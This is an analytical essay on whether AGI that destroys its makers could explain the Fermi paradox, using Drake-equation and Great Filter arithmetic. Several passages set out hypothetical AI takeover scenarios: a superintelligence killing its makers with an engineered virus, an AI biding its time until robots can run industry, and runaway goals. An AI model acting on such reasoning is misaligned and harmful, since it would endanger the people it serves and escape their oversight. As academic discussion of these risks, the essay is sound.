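# Does Building Artificial General Intelligence Help Explain the Fermi Paradox?

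## The Fermi paradox, the Great Filter and where AGI enters

The Fermi paradox is that we see no sign of other civilisations, although they have had many places and a long time to arise. The Milky Way has about a hundred billion stars and is about ten billion years old. A civilisation with a head start of only a few tens of millions of years would have had time to cross the galaxy, even in slow ships, but none seems to have done so. One family of explanations involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work its makers can do. Perhaps civilisations tend to build AGI soon after they discover radio and rockets, and perhaps it then kills them, takes over from them, or carries them between the stars using few resources.

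AGI would change the answer to the paradox only if it affects whether civilisations last, whether they spread, or whether anyone far away can see them. A technology could transform life on its home planet without changing what we see in the sky. Any effect of AGI on those three things would also have to be large enough, and consistent enough across civilisations, to matter.

### Nobody here, nothing heard

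The Fermi paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his companions where everybody was at a lunch at Los Alamos in the summer of 1950, after some talk of flying saucers. He published nothing on the subject. In 1984 Eric Jones wrote to the three surviving guests, and their recollections make up the Los Alamos report *Where is everybody* (1985). One of them, Herbert York, remembered Fermi suggesting that no visitors had come because interstellar flight might be impossible, or never worth the effort, or because technological civilisations might not last long enough to manage it. A civilisation destroyed by its own AI would be an example of the last. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, concludes from the letters that Fermi doubted interstellar travel but did not dispute the existence of extraterrestrials. That may be slightly too simple, since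 York also remembered Fermi working through rough estimates and deciding that visitors should have come long ago. But Gray is right that others first published the argument now named after Fermi, and that the phrase "Fermi paradox" dates only from 1977.

The astrophysicist Michael Hart first stated the argument in full in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975). He starts from what he calls Fact A, that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now. If others existed in the galaxy, he reasons, they would eventually have achieved space travel and settled it, as humans settled the Earth. Since they are not here, he concludes that they do not exist. He sorts the rival explanations into four groups: space travel is physically infeasible, extraterrestrials chose not to come, they have not had time to get here, or they came and left.

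For example, Hart argues that any earlier spacefaring species would probably have had time to reach us. He estimates that crossing the galaxy takes under two million years, which makes the galaxy about 5,000 such intervals old. If nobody has had time to arrive, then the first spacefaring species took 5,000 intervals to appear and the second, humanity, followed within one. That is possible, but it would be quite a coincidence. Almost forty years later, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) re-examined Hart's groups of explanations using newer astronomy and again found it plausible that galaxy-spanning civilisations should exist if any spacefaring ones do.

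The physicist Frank Tipler extended the argument in 1980. According to Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, Tipler replaced Hart's living colonists with machines to avoid the cost of keeping them alive and the risk of losing them. Gray quotes the specification: "a self-replicating universal constructor with intelligence comparable to the human level". This describes AGI without using the name. AGI has therefore been part of the debate since at least 1980, when Tipler's use of it supported those who find the absence of visitors hard to explain. Anyone who now offers AGI as the explanation must also address Tipler's argument.

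The Fermi paradox is often conflated with the Great Silence, the narrower fact that searches have found no signals or other technosignatures, which are observable traces of technology such as a radio transmission, waste heat or an artefact. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, complain about this conflation and add that most people who do the searching are not puzzled by the silence, because they have searched so little. Gray's figures, from surveys up to 2004, show how limited the searches were. Surveys of much of the sky had covered 0.3 GHz of the radio spectrum, and a targeted search of 800 stars had covered 2 GHz. The window usable from the ground runs from 1 to 10 GHz, and in free space it extends to 60 GHz. Typical surveys also observe each position for only minutes, so they would miss a transmitter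 that is usually off.

The absence of visitors is much better established than the radio silence. A small probe could sit unnoticed in the asteroid belt, but we would know if aliens had settled Earth. Their absence is surprising, however, only if we assume that civilizations can travel between stars, want to do so, and persist for millions of years. The radio silence is surprising under fewer assumptions, but much less data supports it.

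Some critics reject the word "paradox". Freitas (1985), in *There Is No Fermi Paradox*, calls the inference from "not observed" to "not there" formally invalid, and Gray lists the unproven premises: that interstellar travel is feasible, that the galaxy would fill quickly, that Earth would be among the worlds settled, and that the settlement would last. These objections are correct if the argument is meant as a deductive proof. They are weaker against the probabilistic version, which concerns only how surprising the two absences would be if civilisations were common, and which premise is most likely to fail.

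### The Drake equation and the meaning of L

For signals, the standard tool is an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961 to estimate how many civilisations in the galaxy are transmitting at any one time. Drake wrote this number as *N*, without the subscript used below to distinguish it from another *N* that comes later.

$$N_{\text{radio}} = R_* \times f_p \times n_e \times f_l \times f_i \times f_T \times L$$

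- $R_*$ is the number of stars that form in the galaxy each year.
- $f_p$ is the fraction of stars with planets.
- $n_e$ is the average number of habitable planets around each of those stars.
- $f_l$ is the fraction of habitable planets on which life develops.
- $f_i$ is the fraction of those on which intelligence develops.
- $f_T$ is the fraction of those that produce a technological civilisation.
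- $L$ is the average time for which such a civilisation stays detectable, usually by radio.

Prantzos (2013), in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, explains why multiplying a yearly rate by a duration gives the number of civilisations. The same reasoning applies to radioactive nuclei in a steady state. If new ones appear at a constant rate and each lasts for a time *L*, the number present settles at the rate times *L*. He also corrects the common mistake of treating *L* as a civilisation's total lifetime, when it is the length of its radio phase. A civilisation that moved all its traffic onto cables would end its *L* but could continue to thrive.

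Prantzos estimates the astronomical part of the Drake equation at roughly 0.1 habitable planets a year, a figure he calls optimistic. He assumes that ten stars form each year, a tenth of them have a suitable mass, and some 13% of those have a suitable planet. The biological and social fractions are unknown. If they all equal 1, every habitable planet produces a civilisation that transmits by radio. A radio phase of 10,000 years would then mean that a thousand civilisations are transmitting now. A phase of 100 years, about as long as humanity's so far, would mean ten, some 25,000 light years apart by Prantzos's formula. If the fractions are low enough, the number falls below one, which means that each civilisation stops transmitting before the next begins. Published estimates of the number have ranged from under a hundred to two million. Prantzos thinks producing such estimates is rather meaningless,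 but he values the equation as a framework for organising ignorance.

The Drake equation has no term for interstellar expansion. It assumes that each civilisation stays at home, transmits for a while and stops. This makes it suitable for analysing the radio silence but not the absence of visitors, since a single civilisation that started travelling a billion years ago could matter more to that question than a thousand that never left.

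### Hanson's Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson supplied a framework with spreading in it. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, lays out the path from dead matter to a civilisation that fills the visible universe as a chain of nine steps, which he does not claim is complete:

1. the right star system, organic compounds included
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple cells, such as bacteria
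4. complex cells, such as those of plants and animals
5. sex
6. organisms made of many cells
7. large-brained animals that use tools
8. humanity's present stage
9. a colonisation explosion

Hanson argues that life on Earth has always moved into whatever niches it could reach, and that it takes only a few members of one species to do so, however uninterested the rest may be. Given a million years, he sees a better than one-in-a-thousand chance that some human descendants start expanding at close to the speed of light. They would rebuild what they found: asteroids into solar collectors, stars into power plants. Yet physics accounts for the planets, stars and galaxies in view as dead objects doing what dead objects do. So among the billion trillion stars whose expanding civilisations could have reached Earth by now, apparently none produced one. (Hanson calls this absence "the Great Silence",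 in a wider sense than the one above.)

The chance of passing all nine steps must be tiny, and the Great Filter is whatever makes it tiny. Biologists have plausible accounts in which the early steps are not especially hard, and technological optimists have a plausible account of the last step, but these accounts cannot all be right.

An early filter acts before the stage that humanity has reached. If the origin of life or of complex cells is extremely improbable, we see no other civilizations because life almost never gets that far, and humanity has already passed the unlikely step. A late filter acts after our stage, so species like ours are common but something stops them between the eighth step and the ninth. Hanson concludes that the easier the early steps look, the worse humanity's prospects are. Finding independent life on Mars, for instance, would suggest that the first steps are easy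 and that more of the filter lies in later ones.

The dates of the early steps are limited evidence of how hard those steps were. Hanson illustrates this with someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, where the locks would take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Success is very rare. But when all five locks do open within the hour, the third takes 0.20 hours on average and the fourth and fifth take 0.24 each, even though the fifth is ten times harder than the fourth. Major innovations appear in the fossil record at roughly even intervals, as we would expect from a series of hard steps, but the intervals don't show whether any step was merely difficult or close to impossible.

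Mills and colleagues dispute that there were any hard steps. They propose that each innovation had to wait until the Earth's surface became fit for it, then arose fairly quickly. An event that looks unique may have happened several times, with the other lineages now extinct, or the first success may have prevented later ones, as when oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the chemical conditions in which life began. They present this as a testable alternative, not a refutation. They also say the Great Filter depends on the hard-steps model, which seems too strong. We infer a filter because we see no sign of other civilisations, and hard steps only give a reason to place it early. If Mills and colleagues are right, the explanation is more likely to lie in the late steps, or in a flaw in Hanson's premise that civilisations expand and that we would see the results.

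AGI appears in Hanson's essay mostly as a means of colonisation. He thinks the most likely colonists are self-reproducing machine intelligences weighing less than a kilogram, while his list of possible disasters names nuclear war and ecological collapse. But in September 1996 a correspondent on a mailing list had already suggested to him that the filter might lie ahead, in a need for AI systems that are benevolent and able to contain ruthless ones. Hanson (1996), in *Re: The Great Filter*, replied that if the filter lies ahead, humanity has a chance of about 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> of ever starting a wave of colonisation.

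That figure assumes that the late steps account for the whole filter, but they may account for only part of it. Hanson prefers a model with eleven steps, each cutting the odds by a factor of a hundred: the right star, nine hard biological steps, and a last one in which humanity either succeeds or soon destroys itself. Together they cut the odds by a factor of 10<sup>22</sup>, about the number of stars in the visible universe. The last step then has only a one percent chance of success, but it still accounts for only two of the twenty-two powers of ten.

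### Where AGI enters the accounts

Hanson's chain lumps together things that AGI could push in opposite directions. The following piece of bookkeeping keeps them apart. It is home-made, and comes from no published source:

$$E = N \times s \times x \times v$$

*E* is the expected number of other civilisations that humanity should have noticed by their expansion. *N* is the average number that reached humanity's present stage early enough, and near enough, for traces of them to have reached us. Next, *s* is the chance that such a civilisation leaves a lasting successor, whether the makers themselves or their machines. Then *x* is the chance that a lasting successor expands, and *v* is the chance that we would notice one that did. If the cases are independent of one another, the chance of noticing nobody at all is

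$$P(\text{nobody}) = e^{-E}$$

An early filter is a small *N*, and the kind of late filter that people fear is a small *s*. A small *x* would explain an empty sky equally well, without anyone necessarily being harmed. If *v* is small, expansion still happens but we don't see evidence of it.

AGI comes too late to explain why few planets reach the human stage, so it can affect only *s*, *x* and *v*, and it can raise or lower each of them. It might destroy a civilisation or help it survive other dangers. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds its makers in nearly every intellectual task, might make starflight much easier, or might have no use for it. The machine successor, an AI system that keeps itself going after its makers have died out or lost control, needs the most careful treatment. The makers' extinction does not count as a failure of *s* if their machines carry on, because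 a probe passing through the solar system would be just as visible whoever had sent it.

Civilisations that stay at home add nothing to *E*, however long they last. They are detectable by radio and count only in the Drake equation, where AGI changes the estimate by shortening or lengthening *L*.

### Why a filter must work almost without exception

Hart saw one main difficulty with explanations that appeal to what civilisations do to themselves. They must hold for every civilisation at all times, because one exception is enough to bring visitors. If the inhabitants of a planet of Vega cared only for spiritual contemplation in 600,000 BC, that would explain why they did not come here that year, but not why their descendants stayed away a thousand years later, or why the inhabitants of Procyon, Sirius and Altair did too. A cause that works 50% or even 90% of the time therefore explains very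 little. Hart accepted that one or two civilisations may have destroyed themselves in war, but thought it implausible that every one of 10,000 had.

The formula shows how strong the filter must be. In the table, *x* and *v* are both 1, meaning that every civilisation that escapes the filter expands and gets noticed.

| Share of civilisations that the filter stops | Chance of noticing nobody if *N* = 10 | Chance of noticing nobody if *N* = 10,000 |
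|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% | effectively zero |
| 90% | 37% | effectively zero |
| 99% | 90% | effectively zero |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 90% |

The argument that a catastrophe must be nearly universal to explain the empty sky is only as strong as the case for a large *N*, the number of civilisations, and nobody knows *N*. A catastrophe that kills 99 in every 100 civilisations would still leave a hundred survivors to account for if there were 10,000 to begin with, but killing nine in ten would be a reasonable explanation if there were only ten. Prantzos likewise concedes that any of the behavioural explanations may be enough when civilisations are few. He sets the threshold at a hundred, which he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

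Failures can also combine. If a tenth of civilisations survive, a tenth of those expand, and we would notice a tenth of those, we would notice only one civilisation in a thousand, even though no single cause is close to universal. Hanson's eleven steps multiply in the same way. But if *N* is very large, a modest late filter is still not enough. Hanson considers the possibility, which he thinks unlikely, that perhaps only one world in a million at humanity's stage avoids devastation, and notes that even this would leave most of the filter to explain.

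The weak point in this argument is the exponential's assumption that each civilisation's fate is independent of the others'. That assumption suits wars and political accidents, but AGI may be different, because its dangers could follow from facts about engineering or mathematics that are the same everywhere. Suppose someone gives 10% credence to the view that AGI permanently ends every civilisation that reaches our stage, machines included, and 90% to the view that it ends half of them. With *N* at 10,000, and *x* and *v* still at 1, an empty sky is certain under the first view and almost impossible under the second. The overall chance of an empty sky is therefore about 10%, all of it from the first view. An AGI filter of this kind requires a reason why AGI ends every civilisation that builds it, and another reason why every civilisation builds it.

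## Whether AGI that destroys its makers explains the silence

An astronomer at Jodrell Bank, the radio observatory in England, has tried to supply both reasons. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that civilisations everywhere develop AI early, and that almost all of them collapse soon afterwards. The argument goes like this:

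1. Other civilisations arise in the Milky Way, and each develops AI, and later superintelligence, as a normal part of its early technical history.
2. AI is dangerous even before it is superintelligent. Rival groups use it as a weapon, and it makes decisions so quickly that a conflict may escalate far beyond what anyone intended, possibly to nuclear war.
3. Superintelligence adds a different danger. It no longer needs its makers, who take up energy and space, and it could get rid of them quickly, for instance with an engineered virus.
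4. A civilisation with settlements on several planets could survive such disasters, because the settlements that escaped would learn from the one that did not. But AI advances much faster than space settlement. Better computers and more data are enough to improve AI, whereas settlers have to deal with limits of energy, materials and biology. Garrett thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or even centuries.
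5. The catastrophe therefore comes while the whole civilisation is still on one planet, which limits its radio phase *L* to roughly 100 to 200 years.

Garrett doubts that merging with machines would save anybody, since biological bodies need complicated upkeep and think slowly, and an AI would gain little from sharing one. He doesn't expect regulation to save many civilisations either. On Earth, countries that adopt AI quickly gain an advantage over those that wait, so some would be tempted to break any rules the rest agreed on. He thinks all technical civilisations probably misjudge badly what AI will do to them, because nothing else in their history moves so fast.

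The evidence for this comes from one planet, where nobody yet knows the outcome. The fourth step also has two problems. First, Garrett remarks on the irony that AI is likely to be a key tool for settling other planets. If so, the gap between the two technologies might close quickly once AI is good enough. Second, distance protects settlers much better from a war or a virus than from a superintelligence trying to eliminate them, because an AI that can wipe out one planet can probably send something to the next.

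### Where the 200 years come from

Garrett puts his estimate of *L* into the Drake equation. For the astronomical terms he uses 0.1 a year, the same figure as Prantzos. For the chance that a habitable planet goes on to produce life, intelligence and technology, he uses another 0.1. He calls this highly optimistic and notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. The result is

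$$N_{\text{radio}} \approx 0.1 \times 0.1 \times L = 0.01\,L$$

If *L* is between 100 and 200 years, only one or two civilisations in the galaxy are transmitting at any time. Large radio telescopes see a very small patch of sky at once, so Garrett would expect their failure to find any.

The agreement is weak evidence because nobody has measured *L*. Its value is an assumption taken from the story about AI, and many other values fit the silence equally well. Suppose that life, intelligence and technology arise ten thousand times less often than Garrett assumes, but that a typical civilisation transmits for a million years, which is thousands of times longer than he assumes. About one civilisation would still be transmitting now. Even with Garrett's optimistic fractions, an *L* of 10,000 years would give only a hundred transmitters in the galaxy, and the searches so far could easily have missed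 them.

*L* is also an average, so a few long-lived civilisations can raise it greatly. If 999 out of 1,000 civilisations go silent after 150 years and the other transmits for ten million years, *L* is about 10,000 years. An average of 200 years therefore requires that hardly any civilisations last long.

Garrett does not follow up another consequence of the optimistic fractions. If one or two civilisations exist at a time and each lasts a century or two, a new one must appear about once a century. That makes ten million civilisations over the last billion years, so *N* in the formula for *E* is ten million. Radio silence requires only that few of them are transmitting now, but any of the ten million could have started to spread. If a lasting successor had a one in ten chance of both expanding and getting noticed (*x* × *v* = 0.1), the expected number of sightings would fall to one only if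 no more than one civilisation in a million left such a successor.

Garrett observes that a civilisation of machines would be "especially well-adapted to space exploration" and could spread through the galaxy despite long journeys and harsh conditions. Astronomers see no civilisations that span many stars, which he takes to support a filter that stops civilisations within a few centuries. But if machines travel so well, it matters a great deal whether they die along with their makers. He concludes that they do, writing of the end of both the biological and the post-biological civilisation. Of the disasters he describes, though, only the war would clearly have that result, since a superintelligence that released a virus to get rid of its makers would survive them.

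### Bailey's argument by elimination

Bailey (2023), who teaches at the National Intelligence University in the United States, reaches a similar conclusion by elimination in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, a paper written for intelligence officers. He rules out natural disasters, citing a 2019 estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that all natural causes together give humanity less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of extinction in any year. He thinks climate change is slow enough for an intelligent species to respond. He also sets nuclear weapons aside because they take scarce expertise to build, governments are afraid to use them, and humanity has lived with them so far. The remaining threat is new technology that is hard to control and not fully understood, and AI is his leading example.

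He compares advanced AI to a second intelligent species on the same planet, and recalls what happened to the Neanderthals when modern humans met them. He uses two ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to answer the hope that AI might be friendlier or have no wish to expand. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal, so a very intelligent AI need not share its makers' values. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to want some of the same things as means to those goals, such as survival, resources and power.

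This argument about the Great Filter leaves out too much. We can infer little about how hard it was for life to begin from a low yearly risk of natural extinction, and that difficulty could be the entire early filter. Bailey rejects a rare origin of life on the grounds that we should assume Earth is typical. But anyone who asks how often life begins must live on a planet where it did, however rare such planets are, so our living on one is poor evidence that they are common.

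Bailey admits there is no astrobiological evidence that AI is the filter. He suggests we might get some by finding alien machines with no trace of the living beings who built them. Such a find would suggest that AI tends to replace its makers, but it would also end the silence that AI was supposed to explain.

Instrumental convergence causes the same difficulty. An AI that kills its makers for their resources has no obvious reason to stop at one planet when there is far more matter and energy elsewhere. Bailey recognises this and wonders whether the filter might be a hostile AI "now moving through the cosmos", destroying any biological rivals that reveal themselves. Unlike Garrett's theory, this one doesn't require each civilisation to destroy itself, since one old and aggressive AI could silence all the others. But that AI would have had to spread across the galaxy without leaving anything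 for us to notice and without yet acting against Earth, so the theory would still need to explain why we haven't detected the AI.

### The killer should be visible

The objection to both accounts predates them. Grace (2010), in *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*, describes two kinds of catastrophe that cannot be part of the Great Filter. One kind, such as a disaster that destroys space itself, is so large that it would have destroyed us too if it had stopped earlier civilisations. The other kind kills people but does not prevent space colonisation. Hostile AI is of this second kind, since a superintelligence would presumably be better at colonising than humans are.

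Hanson argued that we should take the chance of a future disaster seriously, but added in brackets that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (Lewis 2015), first posted on the forum LessWrong, develops this remark into a full argument. Unfriendly AI means AI whose goals turn out badly for humans. If such AIs had destroyed many civilisations like ours, Lewis argues, we would see the AIs spreading across the universe, or they would already have reached us and we would not be here to look. Neither has happened. So the more confident someone is that unfriendly AI is the main danger, the more reason they have to think that few civilisations ever reached our stage.

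Lewis does not conclude that AI is safe. Perhaps only one planet in 10<sup>100</sup> produces intelligent life, which then has a one in ten chance of surviving the AI it builds. AI would then be terribly dangerous but would explain almost none of the silence. One of his commenters pointed out that the destruction of humanity would be a disaster for us, but it is a filter only if it also prevents anything from Earth colonising the galaxy.

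Another commenter, from the Singularity Institute, which worked mainly on the danger from AI, replied that people there had always thought hostile AI makes the Great Filter more puzzling. A third asked whether anyone had ever seriously claimed otherwise, since that claim seemed to replace one unlikely assumption, that every biological civilisation stays at home, with another, that every robotic civilisation does. The readers who answered could point only to lists of possible solutions to the paradox. Garrett and Bailey have since defended at length the idea that hostile AI explains the silence, but Bailey does not say why the machines would be invisible, and Garrett's only answer is that the machines might die too.

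### Counting the makers and the machines together

A worked example shows how much depends on whether the machines survive. Suppose that 1,000 civilisations reached our stage early enough and near enough for us to have noticed them by now, and that *x* × *v* is again 0.1. If half of them leave a lasting successor, we should expect to notice

$$E = 1000 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 50$$

of them, whether they are the original species or the machines that killed it.

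The chance of a lasting successor has two parts. Let *d* be the chance that AGI destroys its makers, and let *m* be the chance that, when it does, the machines last. Leaving other dangers aside,

$$s = (1 - d) + d \times m$$

The first part covers makers who survive, and the second covers machines that outlive them. The table keeps *N* at 1,000 and *x* × *v* at 0.1.

| AGI destroys its makers (*d*) | Machines last when it does (*m*) | Lasting successor (*s*) | Expected sightings (*E*) | Chance of noticing nobody |
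|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 50 | effectively zero |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50 | effectively zero |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 90 | effectively zero |
| 99% | 10% | 11% | 11 | 0.002% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% | 2 | 14% |
| 99% | 0% | 1% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 90% |

The silence is unsurprising only if the chance of a lasting successor falls to about 1%. That requires AGI to destroy its makers almost every time, and the machines to die out almost every time too. If AGI kills 99% of makers but the machines outlast them in a tenth of those cases, we should still have noticed about ten machine civilisations and one whose makers survived.

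Hostile AGI can even make the silence harder to explain, as the commenter from the Singularity Institute said. If other dangers would end 90% of these civilisations without AGI, we would expect ten sightings. If half of them build a hostile AGI before those dangers strike, and the machines last in nine cases out of ten, the share that survive or leave lasting machines rises from 10% to 50%. Expected sightings then rise from ten to fifty, because the machines survive in many cases where the civilisation would have died out anyway.

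The example assumes that machines are as likely as living makers to expand and to be noticed. If surviving machines rarely choose to expand, or if they spread so close to the speed of light that nobody sees them coming, then hostile AGI could be consistent with an empty sky. But the machines' habits, rather than their hostility, would then explain the silence, because friendly machines with the same habits would leave the sky just as empty.

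The objection has less force against Garrett's account of the radio silence. Machines that outlive their makers but stay at home might not use radio, or might use it in ways that hardly leak into space. In either case, *L* would end when the makers died. But the radio silence is the easier of the two absences to explain, and the machines' survival matters a great deal for explaining the absence of visitors.

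### Machines that cannot repair themselves

So the theory works only if the machines stop working too, which could happen in several ways. An AI could kill its makers and then break down because nobody is left to maintain it. AGI can do intellectual work, but its hardware depends on mines, power stations, chip factories and a huge number of workers. If an AI released a deadly virus before robots could run those industries, it would fail once its spare parts ran out.

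One point in this idea's favour is that the same cause could apply to every civilisation. Spreading a disease is probably easier on any planet than running an entire industrial economy without workers, so every civilisation may pass through a period in which its AI could kill everybody but could not replace them.

It seems unlikely that AI would nearly always destroy its makers in that period. An AI that plans ahead and wants anything in the long run has a strong reason to wait until the robots are ready. That leaves accidents, AI used as a weapon, and AI that is indifferent to its own future. Each of these may be common, but together they would have to destroy about 99 in every 100 civilisations. Meanwhile, the makers would be automating their industries for ordinary economic reasons, which would end the dangerous period. Garrett says that AI might depend on its makers but finds it hard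 to imagine that a superintelligence would.

A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* proposed a related limit. The smallest industry that can maintain itself may be too large to fit into a starship, so civilisations expand only as far as they can send spare parts. This limit could apply everywhere, because it would be a fact about engineering. But it would hold back living settlers and friendly machines as much as hostile ones, so if it explains the silence, it does so whether or not AGI destroys its makers.

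### Goals that defeat themselves

The machines might instead have goals that lead them to shut down. Commenters on the same post discussed an AI told to keep everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the sun lasts. It might "wirehead" everyone (stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains directly), blow up the sun, and then switch itself off because its task was complete.

Another reader answered that the AI might still send out probes if they took few resources to make and it wanted to make success as certain as possible. The probes would gather resources and guard against anything going wrong, such as the sun surviving the attempt to destroy it or aliens restarting it. An AI whose goal has an end point would therefore stay at home only if it also accepted some risk of failure, or if its makers had given it a reason to avoid taking more resources than it needs. One commenter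 suspected that an AI restrained in this way would usually be somebody's attempt at a friendly AI.

Some hostile AIs would surely have limited goals, but it is difficult to see why nearly all would. Bailey uses the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, to show that AI could be hostile. But if the thesis is right, goals should differ between civilisations, and between AIs within the same civilisation. Just one AI with a goal that more resources would serve could be enough to break the silence.

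A common cause would have to be something like a general tendency of intelligent machines to tamper with their own goals until nothing outside them matters. Even then, an AI would have to lose interest in the world after destroying its makers but before launching a probe, because surviving makers could build something else and a probe could keep copying itself. An AI that stays at home forever in a state of bliss has not died, so it counts as a lasting successor that does not expand.

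### War that destroys everyone

A nuclear war escalated by AI fits Garrett's conclusion better than the other disasters he describes. Neither side has to plan anyone's extinction, so we don't need to explain why an intelligent machine would bring about its own end. The AI can also be fairly primitive. It only has to be fast and control weapons, so it's plausible that the war would come before any machine can look after itself.

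Such a war, however, depends on politics. A civilisation might have one government when it develops AI, or no large stock of weapons, or commanders who insist on making the decision themselves. Hart doubted that every one of 10,000 civilisations destroyed itself in war, and that doubt applies here almost unchanged. AI would make each war faster and perhaps more likely, but it would not obviously remove the differences that let some civilisations escape. The war would also have to kill everyone, or at least prevent the survivors from ever rebuilding, which is much harder than destroying a civilisation once.

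If the AIs are more advanced and fight each other, a further problem is that wars tend to have winners. The winning AI may have lost most of its factories, but it would no longer have rivals. It could also put a backup somewhere safe more easily than its makers could, because a machine on a moon or an asteroid needs no air, food or company. Machines should therefore be confined to one planet for a shorter time than living things are. Garrett's race between AI and space settlement helps to explain why the makers would die, but settling space in time looks much easier for the machines.

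### Machines that stay tools

Machines might also stop without conflict. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, argues that intelligent species tend to die out because they stop having enough children. As a species becomes safe from predators, reduces infant mortality, invents contraception and grows comfortable, its birth rate falls. The global fertility rate fell from 5.3 births per woman in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. Dougan extends the trend to a long-term rate of 1.35, which would leave ten million people in 2549 and ten thousand shortly after the year 3000. He expects the same forces to act on any civilisation.

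Dougan sees that machines are a problem for this theory. As populations shrink, machines will take over more of the work, so why don't we see them colonising the galaxy? He answers that machines will not become conscious. He expects them to remain tools, which will lose their purpose and stop operating when the last of their users dies.

Dougan cites the absence of machines colonising the universe as evidence that machines will not become conscious. But we would see the same empty sky if no other civilisation had ever existed, whatever machines are capable of. We can't infer from the silence that alien machines stayed tools unless we already know that there were alien machines.

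It is also unclear why consciousness should matter. To spread between stars, a machine has to obtain materials, repair itself and make copies of itself. Bacteria do all of this, and few people think they are conscious. A self-replicating probe could be purely a tool and keep following its instructions long after its makers had died.

The slow decline that Dougan predicts would make self-maintaining machines more likely. Ten thousand people could not run an advanced economy by themselves, so for them to live in comfort, their machines must already mine, manufacture and make repairs with almost no help. Those machines could physically keep running without anybody, so somebody would have to make sure they stopped. For the decline to explain the silence, nobody could launch a self-copying probe during the centuries it lasts. Dougan's demographic forecast would also have to hold everywhere, although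 groups that kept having large families would become a growing share of any shrinking population.

### Combining the failures

None of these failures seems likely to happen almost everywhere by itself, but the chance that at least one happens can be much higher. To outlast its makers, a hostile AI has to avoid destroying itself in a war, have an industry that runs without workers, and have goals that keep it operating. If it had a 20% chance of meeting each condition, and the chances were independent, it would meet all three only 0.8% of the time. In the example with 1,000 civilisations, that would make *m* very small.

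The makers would still have to die nearly every time, but many of the things that would make hostile machines fragile would also give the makers a better chance of surviving. An AI that cannot run an economy needs its makers alive and is probably easier for them to control. An AI whose goals collapse may become harmless before it kills anyone. If an AI is competent enough to defeat every attempt to stop it, that competence also makes it more likely to keep itself running afterwards. So *d* and *m* would tend to rise together, whereas the theory works only if *d* is high and *m* is low. War is the main exception, since it can kill the makers without a competent machine.

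If AGI usually kills its makers, and surviving machines would expand where we could see them, then either the machines and their makers almost always destroy each other or humanity is among the first to reach this stage. Mutual destruction faces all the difficulties above. Being among the first, even in a galaxy ten billion years old, would be no coincidence if life or intelligence is so rare that most galaxies never produce a civilisation. In that case an early filter explains the silence, and AGI could be as deadly as Garrett fears without having contributed to it.

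Between these two options, hostile AGI could explain much of the silence if *N* is modest. If *N* is 100 and *x* × *v* is still 0.1, AGI catastrophes that ended nine in ten civilisations, along with their machines, would reduce the expected sightings from ten to one. That failure rate is believable, but with the ten million civilisations that Garrett's optimistic values imply, it would still leave a hundred thousand expected sightings.

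## Nuclear war and engineered pandemics as filters

Nuclear war and engineered pandemics avoid the main difficulty with hostile AGI as a filter, which is that an AI able to kill its makers might outlast them and spread. If a war or pandemic kills everyone on a planet, nothing remains there that could travel or transmit, so a galaxy full of such planets would look as empty as ours does. Mills and colleagues give nuclear war as an example of a late filter, provided it reliably destroys every technological species before the species becomes interstellar.

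That condition is hard to meet. Even in the earlier example, with only 1,000 civilisations, about 99% of them had to leave no lasting successor. Nuclear war depends on a few leaders, and in some civilisations those leaders will be careful or lucky. Engineered pandemics could be harder to avoid, because one day a million people might each be able to start one.

### Sotos's model of biotechnology

A physician with the California National Guard has worked out how long a civilisation could last once many people are able to end it. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses two numbers:

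- *n* is the number of people, groups or governments that have the means to end the civilisation.
- *p* is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year, whether through hatred, mental illness or incompetence.

(Sotos writes these as *E* and *P*, but *E* already stands for expected sightings.) Each of the *n* actors leaves the civilisation alone for a year with probability 1 − *p*. If they act independently, the chance that nobody has ended it after *y* years is

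$$C(y) = (1-p)^{ny} \approx e^{-npy}$$

Setting this to one half gives a median survival time of about 0.7/(*np*) years. The average lifetime *L* is less than 1/(*np*). In the Drake equation, the number of civilisations transmitting at any time is therefore smaller than the number that appear each year divided by *np*.

For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts *n* at about 2, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. A median survival time of 1,000 years then requires each of them to have no more than a 0.035% chance per year of ending civilisation. Biotechnology could make *n* far larger. Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, and found about 1.5 million names on articles about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015, almost 180,000 of them on five or more articles. He accepts that far fewer people can engineer an organism today, but he imagines hospitals that write genetic programs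 for individual cancer patients and deliver them in viruses. If the world had as many hospitals per person as the European Union, about a million people might do this every working day.

If *n* is a million and each of these people has a one in a billion chance per year of ending civilisation, which Sotos calls optimistic, the danger *np* is 0.001 a year. The average survival time is then 1,000 years and the median is about 700 years, compared with Garrett's 100 to 200 years for the radio phase. If the number of capable people grew by 2% a year, the median would fall to about 135 years.

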